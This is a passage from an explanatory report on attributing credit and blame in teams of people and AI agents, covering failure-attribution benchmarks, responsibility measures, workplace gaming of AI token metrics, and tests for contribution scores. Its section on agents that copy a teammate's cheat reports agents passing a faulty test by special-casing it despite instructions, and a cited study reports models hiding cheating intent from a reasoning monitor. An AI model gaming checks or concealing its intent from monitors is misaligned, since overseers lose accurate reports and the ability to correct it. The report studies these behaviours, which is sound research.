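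Another approach is to replay a natural failure and check when success became impossible. Naagarajan and Streif did this for single agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. Of 596 failed runs by one model, only 66 contained a decisive action, meaning one that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with a decisive action ranged from 0% to 87% across the agents and tasks they examined.

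When an agent gives up, no particular step made success impossible, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it gave up. This is sensible, but it makes the answer easy to guess. In groups of runs where most failures involved an agent giving up, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. A high score on those groups is therefore little evidence that a method can diagnose failures.

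### Responsibility by degrees

Some failures have no single culprit. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifyMAS* that coordination errors may be visible only when someone compares the logs of several agents, and their answer key can name more than one agent. A method can then earn partial credit by blaming every agent. On a benchmark of this type that Xu and Gao examined, this approach scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. It was exactly right in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

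Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives each agent a score instead of a yes or no. As in the earlier voting example, the score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that agent decisive.

The same formula applies to mistakes by AI agents. The table shows the original population run and a variation in which the checker is absent and the coder accidentally leaves out a town.

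| What went wrong | Earliest decisive error | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher copies a wrong figure and the checker misses it | Researcher | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The researcher copies a wrong figure and the coder leaves out a town | Researcher or nobody | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the original run, correcting either agent would have been enough, so each has a degree of 1. In the variation, the total stays wrong unless both agents are corrected. The researcher's mistake becomes decisive only after someone corrects the coder's, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, so a developer could not learn from it that the second team needs two repairs.

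The variation also shows that the definition of a decisive error is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues assume that correcting a step makes the later steps right too, so the researcher's mistake is decisive. Liao and colleagues let the run continue after the correction. The coder may then leave out the town again, in which case no single correction makes the run succeed and there is no decisive error.

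Degrees of responsibility are less suitable for dividing a bill, because they need not add up to 1. They also depend on how many others made the same mistake. If three agents vote on an answer and two are wrong, each wrong agent has a degree of 1, but if all three are wrong, each has a degree of only 1/2. If a developer used three copies of one model, a shared weakness could therefore lower each copy's degree of responsibility, though this would not make the weakness less serious.

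### Causation and culpability

An agent can cause a failure without being to blame for it, or break a rule without causing any harm. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, separate these judgments in a system for auditing AI agents, including agents that control robots. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, which makes it harder to shift blame by altering the record. After a failure, the audit has three stages:

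1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
2. It calculates degrees of responsibility for the remaining agents, and reruns the incident without each suspected cause to confirm that the cause mattered.
3. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that somebody had registered in advance.

An agent is culpable only if it helped to cause the failure and also broke a duty. In the population example, if the checker had a duty to compare each figure with its source, it is culpable along with the researcher. If its only duty was to check the arithmetic, it was involved in the failure but is not culpable. An agent that broke a duty to save a backup copy would not be culpable for the wrong total either, because the missing copy did not help to cause it.

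Du and Chen tested Audita on a team that solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers that worked in parallel, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. They introduced faults and examined 145 resulting failures in three batches. Under their standard, nearly all of these had joint causes. Typically, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator let it affect the team's answer. The researchers put the share of failures with joint causes at 95–98%, although their counts of 56 out of 57, 43 out of 47 and 39 out of 41 give 91–98%.

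The high share of joint causes partly reflects the team's design. If one of three solvers is wrong and the aggregator is supposed to report the majority answer, the other two should outvote the mistake, so most of the remaining failures will also involve the aggregator. A team in which each agent does a separate job and no agent catches errors might have far fewer joint causes.

Du and Chen then measured how far each method's verdicts were from the responsibility their standard assigned. An error of 0 would be a perfect match.

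| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge naming one culprit | 0.589 |
| Correcting one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita as a firm could deploy it, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

The deployable version looks best against a standard of truth that contains Du and Chen's own rule about duties. Under that rule, an agent that broke no duty is not culpable, whatever it caused. Audita uses the duties in its calculation, unlike the Shapley value. When the researchers removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, much worse than the Shapley value's 0.223. The result therefore shows that the duty rule helps a method match a standard that includes the same rule, not that Audita measures responsibility better than the Shapley value.

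A fairer comparison would give both methods the same information, for example by setting to zero the Shapley share of any agent that broke no duty. Alternatively, lawyers or insurers could decide the cases without seeing either method's results. Even under the existing standard, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the agents ran on the smallest of three models.

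The rule about duties also explains why Audita did slightly better without the correct answer. A solver can follow every instruction, reason consistently and still get a problem wrong. Under the standard this is an honest error, but Audita treats it as a breach of duty when given the correct answer. Du and Chen prove that when honest errors are possible, no test based only on the record can clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

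### Accidents with no culprit

A language model asked to name a culprit may name one even when nobody is at fault. In 300 of the simulated robot accidents used to test Audita, nobody was responsible. Audita blamed no one, but the language-model judges named somebody every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is much weaker than current frontier models, so newer ones may do better. Benchmarks such as Who&When would not show whether they do, because every run in them has a culprit.

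The judges also did poorly when an accident resulted from an agent's failure to act. In 74 other simulated accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because the agent responsible for ordering a halt never did so. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers included the silent agent in the list of suspects. A log of agents' actions doesn't record a missing order, so a reader has to know who should have given it.

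The same difficulty may affect existing answer keys. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of Who&When's runs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and the experts did not blame it. Some of these agents may have had no realistic chance to notice the mistake, while others may have failed in their assigned role.

Audita's error was zero on all five main types of simulated accident. This mostly shows that it applies its own definitions correctly when it can rerun an incident exactly. On Who&When's fixed logs, which don't allow reruns, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for ordinary prompts to the same model. Exact reruns also require control over the model and its randomness, which a firm that rents its model may not have.

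Even with perfect reruns, someone would still have to decide what each agent's duties were. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If the checker in the population example came from an outside supplier, the supplier's liability could depend entirely on whether the contract said "check the figures" or "check the arithmetic". The firm and the supplier would need to agree on that wording before a failure, because afterwards each would have a reason to prefer different wording.

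## How people and agents respond when their scores count

People who know how a score works can change their behavior to raise it. Some changes improve the work. Others are gaming, which means raising one's score without raising the value of the work. A score that described contributions well when nothing depended on it may therefore stop doing so once a firm uses it to set pay or a developer uses it to train agents. But a firm that avoids individual scores altogether has a different problem, which economists worked out first.

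### Free-riding when a team shares its output

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies teams whose members choose how hard to work when nobody can observe their individual efforts. In a simple version, A works at level a, B works at level b, and the team's output is a + b. A's burden from working is a²/2 and B's is b²/2, so each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

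Each extra unit of effort by A adds 1 to output, while the cost to A of extra effort rises in proportion to a, A's current effort. Extra effort is therefore worthwhile until a reaches 1. If both members work at that level, output is 2, each member's cost is 0.5, and the surplus is 1.

If they share the output equally, A's payoff is (a + b)/2 − a²/2. A gains only 0.5 from each extra unit of output, so A stops at a = 0.5, and B does the same. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If A receives a fraction s of the output, the efforts are s and 1 − s, and the surplus is 1 − [s² + (1 − s)²]/2, which is highest when s is one half. Larger teams lose more of the possible surplus. Ten people with equal shares would each work at a tenth of the best level and obtain only 19% of it.

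Holmström proved that no rule can restore full effort if it depends only on total output and always pays out exactly that output, even if it includes bonuses above some level of output and fines below it. Suppose both members should work at 1, but output comes to 1.5 instead of 2. Either of them could have caused this by working at 0.5, which saves 0.375 in effort. To deter both, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least 0.375, or 0.75 in total. But total pay falls by only 0.5, the same as output, so at least one member would save more in effort by working at 0.5 than they lost in pay.

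Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider who can keep some of the money. For example, an owner could pay each member 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Each member would then work at 1 if they expected the other to do the same. But if A expects B to do nothing, A would have to bear a cost of 2 to earn 1, so both might do nothing. The owner also profits when the team narrowly fails, because the owner keeps everything if output comes to 1.9.

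A developer who trains AI agents doesn't face this constraint, because training rewards don't come out of a budget. Difference rewards, for instance, give each agent the full amount by which it improves the team's result, however large the total.

In the additive case, an employer with accurate contribution scores could also solve the problem by paying A exactly a and B exactly b, which would restore full effort and distribute all of the output. This does not work when both members are indispensable, because the Shapley value then gives each of them half of their joint output. Each again receives only half of any extra output, even if every coalition value is correct.

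Real teams often do better than this theory suggests. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017), in *Team Incentives and Performance*, offered a team bonus in randomly chosen shops of a 193-shop German retail chain. The bonus raised sales by 3%, and every dollar the chain spent on it brought in $2.10 of operating profit. The other shops had no bonus, so the experiment shows that team pay can work but doesn't compare it with individual pay. One likely reason teams do better than predicted is that colleagues notice slacking. The supermarket cashiers discussed earlier worked faster when a fast colleague could see them.

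Social pressure of this kind is probably weaker across a whole company. Stoller reports that Mimecast, the security firm that gives employees no credit for time saved with AI, ties bonuses partly to company-level outcomes. If a thousand people share a bonus equally, each receives a tenth of a cent from an extra dollar. This gives them little reason to work harder, but also little reason to inflate an individual score.

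### Work that the score leaves out

Individual pay creates a different problem when a score covers only part of the job. Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that a bonus for one task affects how much attention a person gives to every other task.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week on a fixed salary and is equally happy to write code or help colleagues. An hour of coding is worth 1 unit to the firm. Each of the first 10 hours of helping is worth 3 units, and further help is worth nothing. The firm asks for 30 hours of coding and 10 of helping, which together produce 60 units.

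If the firm then pays a bonus for code, however small, the engineer does best by coding for all 40 hours. The firm could correctly report that code per engineer rose by a third, from 30 to 40, even though total output fell by a third, from 60 to 40.

Most people would not stop helping colleagues for a tiny bonus, because they also care about friendships and their reputation. But the example shows that a more accurate count of code would not solve the problem, because the loss comes from paying for one task and not the other. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an unmeasured task matters enough, a firm may do better paying a fixed salary than a bonus for the tasks it can measure.

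They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. This is practical for sales and record-keeping, but less so for helping colleagues, since the best person to explain a piece of code is often the engineer who wrote it. A true leave-one-out contribution would include this help, because the team would lose it if the engineer left, but firms usually pay for something easier to count.

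### Whether to reward or penalize a colleague's success

Even when a firm can see what each person produces, it has to decide how colleagues' results should affect a person's rating. A rating can be relative, so a colleague's success lowers it, or team-based, so a colleague's success raises it. Yildirim models this choice for people who work mainly to build a reputation.

In the model, each person's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see a rating and set pay equal to the person's expected talent. Colleagues tend to have similar talent because they went through the same hiring and training. A colleague's strong result therefore raises employers' estimate of a person's talent. It also makes the person's own strong result look more like talent and less like effort, which weakens the incentive to work.

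If luck is unrelated between colleagues and employers see only the rating of the person they are hiring, a team-based rating is best when luck varies more than talent, and a relative rating is best when talent varies more. The table applies Yildirim's formulas to two colleagues whose talents have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Effort is measured in the model's units and is equally burdensome for both people.

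| | Variance of luck is 4 | Variance of luck is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own output in the best rating | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Weight on the colleague's output | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Effort with the best rating | 0.206 | 0.830 |
| Effort if the rating uses own output only | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Effort if employers see both outputs | 0.188 | 0.740 |

In these examples, giving the colleague's output the best weight raises effort by only 3% or 4% compared with ignoring it. Keeping ratings confidential has a larger effect. If all employers see both people's ratings, the firm does best here by disclosing both outputs, and effort is 9% to 11% lower than with the best confidential ratings. Employees would still prefer public ratings, because they would work less for the same average pay.

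Shared luck makes relative ratings more attractive. If a recession hurts two salespeople equally, subtracting one's result from the other's removes much of the effect. Yildirim traces this argument to Holmström's 1982 paper. In the first column of the table, the best rating is relative if the correlation between the two people's luck exceeds 0.225.

The model gives each person a separate task with its own observable output, so these results do not solve the problem of team production. The basic version also leaves out helping and sabotage. Under a relative rating, improving a colleague's work can lower the helper's own rating. Yildirim notes that some companies abandoned such rankings partly to encourage collaboration.

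### One member under several names

A member may be able to raise their score without changing the team's output by registering as several members. Suppose A and B are both indispensable to an output of 100, so each has a Shapley value of 50. If B registers as two agents and splits the work so that both are required, all three registered members are indispensable and each receives 33.3, which gives B 66.7 in total. If B registered as ten required agents, B would receive 90.9.

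If B1 and B2 are instead interchangeable copies, splitting lowers B's total share. The work requires A but only one of the copies, so A's share rises to 66.7 and the copies receive 16.7 each, for a total of 33.3. Copying raises B's total in a different kind of team, where A or B alone could produce the full 100.

| B's total share | One name | Two required agents | Two interchangeable copies |
|---|---|---|---|
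| A and B both indispensable | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Either A or B suffices | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

B can therefore gain in either team by choosing the right kind of split, even though the team still produces 100. The gain comes from the symmetry axiom, which treats two names as two equal claimants. If A's and B's outputs add up, neither kind of split changes B's total.

Computer scientists use the term false-name manipulation for cases where one participant poses as several to gain a larger share. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that it affects several standard rules for dividing gains, including the Shapley value and the core. When companies pay for training data according to how much each dataset improves a model, a seller can likewise upload one dataset under two names and collect more in total.

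In *A Marketplace for Data* (2019), Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar propose reducing the payment for each dataset according to how similar it is to the others. This removes the gain from copying, but it also penalizes two honest sellers who happen to have similar data, and the payments no longer add up to the full value.

The Banzhaf value is another defence against splitting. Under it, B's total in both teams in the table would be 50 with one name, 50 with two and 37.5 with three. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) study this kind of robustness more generally in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. But Banzhaf shares do not generally add up to the full output, so a firm dividing a fixed sum would need to rescale them, which could restore the incentive to split.

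A simpler solution is to count all agents under one owner's control as one member. This works inside a company that knows who runs each agent. In an open marketplace, someone would have to verify who owns the accounts, which a formula for dividing the money can't do.

### Scoring staff on AI use at Meta

Between late 2025 and late 2026, Meta added AI use to its performance system and then withdrew part of the change. In November 2025, the company told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in their 2026 reviews, according to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025). Meta left the measure out of the 2025 reviews but encouraged employees to mention their achievements with AI in self-assessments.

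Meta's performance system tracked hundreds of indicators, which came to include AI-assisted coding and the number of tokens an engineer used, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, which relays a report by The Information. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, each about four characters long.

Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that one employee independently built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest users of AI tokens among Meta's more than 85,000 staff. It awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens, and the top user's 281 billion could have cost more than $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down in April 2026, two days after news of it broke. Meta said it had not asked for this.

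There is reasonable evidence that some staff gamed the counts. Munis reports that employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals. Employees told WIRED that colleagues had prompted AI tools repeatedly, or for frivolous reasons, to raise internal usage figures. In April, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff in a memo not to use AI tools just for the sake of using them. These accounts don't show how many people did this or how many of the 60 trillion tokens they wasted.

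Heavy token use can also be productive. According to Munis, Bosworth said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight for no purpose could have the same token count as that engineer.

It is much less certain that token counts led to anyone being laid off. In July, 26 employees sued Meta over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. They allege that the company used AI systems, token dashboards, activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted rankings to choose whom to dismiss (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). All 26 had taken protected leave, during which they could not build up many of these scores. Meta says that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

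The court has not decided who is right. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that it refused to halt the dismissals but found "serious questions going to the merits". The court also ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs whose work visas depended on their jobs. Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* points out that such claims are hard to prove because workers often know little about how an employer used AI.

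If the allegation is correct, the error is basic. An employee who works six months of the year will use half as many tokens as a full-year colleague with the same daily rate of AI use. Dividing by days worked would remove that difference, but token use would still not measure contribution.

In a September memo, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". It directed managers to consider the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the difficulty of the problems instead. Meta also dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion from its guidance for staff in general, according to WIRED.

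Meta presents this as a clarification. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluation. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that some employees disagree. According to the lawsuit, these labels corresponded to usage, but that would not prove that managers relied on them. The gaming requires only that employees thought usage might count.

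Gaming may not have been the only reason for the change. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a June Financial Times report that Google was limiting Meta's supply of tokens. It is also hard to tell whether the new guidance reduced waste, because Meta was testing an AI agent called Hatch with staff at the same time, and employees told WIRED that Hatch used more tokens than earlier tools. Total consumption could therefore keep rising even if nobody was inflating it.

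### Amazon's leaderboard and its new guideline

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and ranked developers on a leaderboard by their AI use. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that some developers assigned AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the leaderboard. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company withdrew the leaderboard.

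Tilo dates the ranking to June, while Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) says it began and ended in May. Amazon said the dashboard was a test version and was never a formal or approved tool. As at Meta, people responded to a ranking whose official consequences were unclear.

Amazon kept using such measures. In October it published a guideline for software engineers with a memo that calls its AI metrics "deeply flawed" but still appropriate if managers use them with judgment. According to Tilo, the memo says Amazon has relied on token use, AI adoption and the number of code changes partly because long-term outcomes take time to appear and are hard to isolate. The company therefore measured inputs partly because joint output is hard to measure.

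The memo defends the metrics as having correlated well with the results that matter. That may be true, but it may not justify using them to judge individuals. Strong teams may adopt new tools earlier, in which case AI use would correlate with good results even if the tools contributed little. The correlation may also weaken once employees benefit from a higher count. Suppose productive engineers use a million tokens a day and others use 200,000. Anyone in the second group can reach a million by running an agent on a pointless task, without doing any more useful work.

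The memo's advice to managers is more promising because it treats an unusual number as a reason to ask questions. It tells them to look at teams around the 90th percentile of AI adoption to check whether heavy use has led to matching gains, and at teams around the 10th percentile to find out why AI is not helping. It also says that an engineer who explains why a tool doesn't suit the work is showing good judgment. But the memo does not say whether managers may use the metrics in formal reviews or promotions, and engineers who are unsure may act as if managers can.

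Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalized deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to inflate than a token total because someone has to use the code, but deciding what counts as useful is difficult.

### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheat

AI agents can start gaming a check without any pay or further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most of the agents had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. They were instructed not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code specifically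 to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The gap between 4% and 94% may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. Vaid also planted different numbers of accepted cheats in otherwise comparable records, which gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

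| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A firm that explains its scoring rule to agents may encourage gaming even if it forbids it.

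Any contribution score based on the faulty test would also be wrong. An honest agent that reported the problem would score zero, and a cheating agent would get credit for completing the task. A counterfactual rerun would not help, because the team would fail the test without the cheat, so the cheat would still seem to be a real contribution. The score would also leave out the effect on teammates, since one accepted cheat can lead the rest of a team to cheat.

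Cheating can spread even when no label marks it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Cheating largely stopped when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

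One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain this, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Developers should therefore test the particular model and setting. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, planted the first cheat and involved only programming, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

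A score based on agents' own reports could also mislead. Suppose two agents each make a program 5% faster, but one of them reports a gain of 20%. A developer who relied on the reports would give that agent too much credit, but could catch the error by timing both programs.

Agents that collude can also make a rule-following teammate a real cause of harm. This is one reason to examine each agent's duties as well as its causal role, as Audita does.

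### Outside audits and early warnings

Audits reduce the copying but do not stop it. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalized. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, even though nearly all of the cheats they could see were labeled as rejected.

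The reviewer did its own task almost perfectly, but the team still had a serious problem. One explanation is that the record shows other agents a method that passes the test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests future research on whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. The experiments tested neither measure.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record contained no "accepted" label, a message in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment with teams that contained one cheater, two such messages reduced the number from 61 of 80 to 2 of 80. But once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. So it matters whether an auditor checks work before or after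 other agents see it.

If a firm publishes a ranking of its employees every week but audits it only once a year, they also have months to copy whatever moves a colleague up. An auditor who samples work before the firm publishes a score could catch the problem sooner. The auditor should be independent of the people being scored and of whoever chose the measure, since both may want the numbers to look good.

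### Keeping a score for diagnosis only

A firm or developer can also remove the reason for gaming a score by using it only to find problems. The best evidence for this approach comes from AI training. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers included the monitor's judgments in the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intent to cheat, so the monitor became less useful.

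A monitor that detects cheating can lose some of its usefulness even if the developer leaves it out of the training reward. If the developer trains twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest detected cheats, the choice favours versions that hide cheating better as well as versions that cheat less. The pressure to hide cheating is weaker than when the agent is trained directly against the monitor, but it grows with the number of versions the developer compares.

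Ratings of people show a similar but smaller effect. Two supervisors agree less about an employee when the employer uses their ratings than when researchers collect them. This difference may reflect supervisors' motives more than employees gaming the ratings, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Still, it suggests that a firm will learn more from ratings that don't affect pay.

Diagnostic scores are hard to keep separate from performance ratings in practice because managers remember what they have read. Mimecast says that it does not reward people for how much they use AI. But according to Stoller, its managers receive regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and employees who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend toward a lower rating. An employee could reasonably conclude that AI use affects their rating.

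A company that wants usage data only for diagnosis could give managers only team totals. These would be enough to find a team whose tools do not work, and individuals would have much less reason to inflate their usage. The company would still need another basis for setting pay.

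## Testing a contribution score before it is used

A firm or developer can test a contribution score before relying on it. A good check combines several tests that expose different errors.

### Simulated teams and repeated measurements

A scoring method can be tested on simulated teams, where each member's true contribution is known, unlike in real teams. The tester decides how much each member contributes and generates the output of many such teams. The tester then gives the method only the data it would have in practice. The method fails if its scores are far from the contributions the tester set.

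Suppose simulated projects are worth 30 with one engineer and 20 without. The engineer works on half of all projects, and a reviewer who adds nothing works on 80% of the engineer's projects and 20% of the others. A method that compares the average value of projects with and without each person would give the reviewer a score of 6 instead of 0, because the reviewer's projects average 28 and the rest average 22. A regression that includes both people would correctly give the engineer 10 and the reviewer 0.

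The tester should also simulate conditions that could make the method inaccurate, such as a manager sending the engineer only to difficult projects. A method that passes only when projects are assigned at random is unsuitable for a firm that doesn't assign them that way.

Another test is to score the same work again, with a new run or a different rater. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates how simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders judge 100 pieces of work. Both approve 85, both reject 5, and they disagree about 10. They agree 90% of the time, but since each approves 90 pieces, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 pieces that at least one grader rejected, both rejected only 5. A firm that wants to use rejections to identify weak contributors should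 count this result against the score.

Rare problems also require a large sample. If 2% of work has a serious defect, a random sample of 100 pieces will contain about two defective ones, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective pieces, each miss lowers it by only 2.5 points. A tester can reach that number by deliberately adding defective work, but must then reweight the results to reflect how rare such work is.

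### Other assumptions and new teams

Scores can change when the baseline or the assumed form of teamwork changes, so the tester should recalculate them under every reasonable alternative. A change counts against a score only if it also changes the decision based on that score and nobody can justify one assumption over the other.

In the earlier example of a software team, losing the AI agent would cost 60 if nothing replaced it and 15 if an older model did. If the agent's licence costs 10, the firm should renew it either way. If the licence costs 30, the firm has to find out whether the staff would use the older model. Similarly, the additive and multiplicative models of the three people who worked in pairs both ranked B last but gave B very different shares of a bonus, so only the ranking passes this test.

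To test whether scores carry over to new teams, the tester hides the results of some combinations of people, calculates scores from the rest and uses them to predict the hidden results. In the earlier example with a fourth person, A and B produced 10, A and C 12, B and C 8, and A and D 14. The additive scores predict 10 for B and D and 12 for C and D. If these pairs actually produce 13 and 9, both predictions are wrong by 3. Guessing 11 for each, the average of the four known pairs, would have been wrong by only 2. Scores fail the test if, over many new teams, they predict results no better than the average of the known results does.

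The test should hide whole team combinations instead of random days, because otherwise the method can predict a team's output from that team's other days without using any information about its members. Even a good result does not prove that the scores measure causal effects. If a manager always gives one person the easiest projects, that person's inflated score will predict output well for as long as the manager continues to do so.

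### Comparison with an equal split

A score used to divide money should come closer to the right shares than an equal split would. Suppose three people divide 12,000, and their true shares vary around the equal share of 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. An equal split then has a typical error of 1,000. If the score is unbiased and has reliability r, its typical error is 1,000 × √[(1 − r)/r].

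The firm can also blend the two, giving the score's shares a weight of r and equal shares a weight of 1 − r. The typical error is then 1,000 × √(1 − r).

| Reliability | Equal split | Score alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,528 | 837 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 707 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 500 | 447 |

Dividing credit by the score alone is more accurate than an equal split only when the score's reliability is above 0.5. Managers' ratings for administrative purposes had a reliability of 0.45 in one of the meta-analyses discussed earlier. If that figure applied within a team, a bonus divided strictly by ratings would be slightly further from the true shares than a bonus divided equally.

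The blend looks best in every row only because the example assumes the score's errors are random. If the score consistently favours people who promote themselves, the blend keeps part of that bias and could do worse than an equal split. The calculation also requires a principle for deciding the true shares, such as the Shapley value. It leaves out any effect on how hard people work.

### Attempts to inflate the score

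The tester should also try to cheat the score, for example by registering one agent under two names, splitting its work between them and recalculating. If the agent's total rises, as its Shapley value rose from 50 to 66.7 in the earlier example, the score is unsafe wherever people can create accounts freely.

Another test is to pad the record with activity that changes nothing, such as splitting one message into five or adding code that never runs. The score should stay the same. A score based on recall, the fraction of relevant files an agent finds, fails this test because an agent can get full marks by returning every file in the project. A score that counts submissions also fails. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks according to an outside check.

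Passing these tests before launch is not enough, because people will think of tricks that the tester did not. Jarmak describes a common pattern in which a measured score keeps rising after independently judged quality has peaked. To detect this, a firm needs a second measure of quality that does not affect anyone's pay.

A firm with twenty departments could first link pay to the score in ten of them, chosen at random. Suppose that after six months the average score has risen by 25% in those ten and by 5% in the others, but that reviewers who don't know which department produced each piece of work find no difference in quality or quantity between the two groups. The extra rise is then probably gaming, or effort that has moved from unscored work to scored work, and the firm should stop linking pay to the score.

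### Matching tests to uses

A noisy score can be good enough for training AI agents. Suppose one way of working is 0.1 better than another, and a single comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One comparison favours the better way 54% of the time, barely more often than chance, but the average of 400 comparisons favours it 98% of the time.

Averaging does not reduce systematic errors. If the score also overrates the worse way by 0.2, the average of 400 comparisons will favour the worse way 98% of the time. A developer should therefore worry less about reliability than about whether useless actions consistently earn credit.

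Dismissal is different because each error harms one person, and later errors do not cancel it. Suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 employees contribute very little. Even a score that flags 90% of them and only 5% of everyone else would flag 18 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so 73% of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly. The score might still be useful for deciding whom to offer help, provided that managers do not treat a flag as evidence of poor performance.

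| Use | Most important tests | Result that should rule out the use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Repeated runs, and reruns with the suspected step corrected | The developer finds faults no faster with the score than without it |
| Training agents | Simulated teams and padding | Useless actions consistently earn credit |
| Choosing an agent for a new team | Prediction of new combinations | The score predicts no better than the average |
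| Dividing a bonus | Comparison with an equal split, other baselines, splitting names | The shares have larger errors than equal ones, or people can inflate them |
| Dismissal | All of the tests, plus an investigation of the individual case | The case depends on a score that the employee cannot check or challenge |

### Intervals and joint scores

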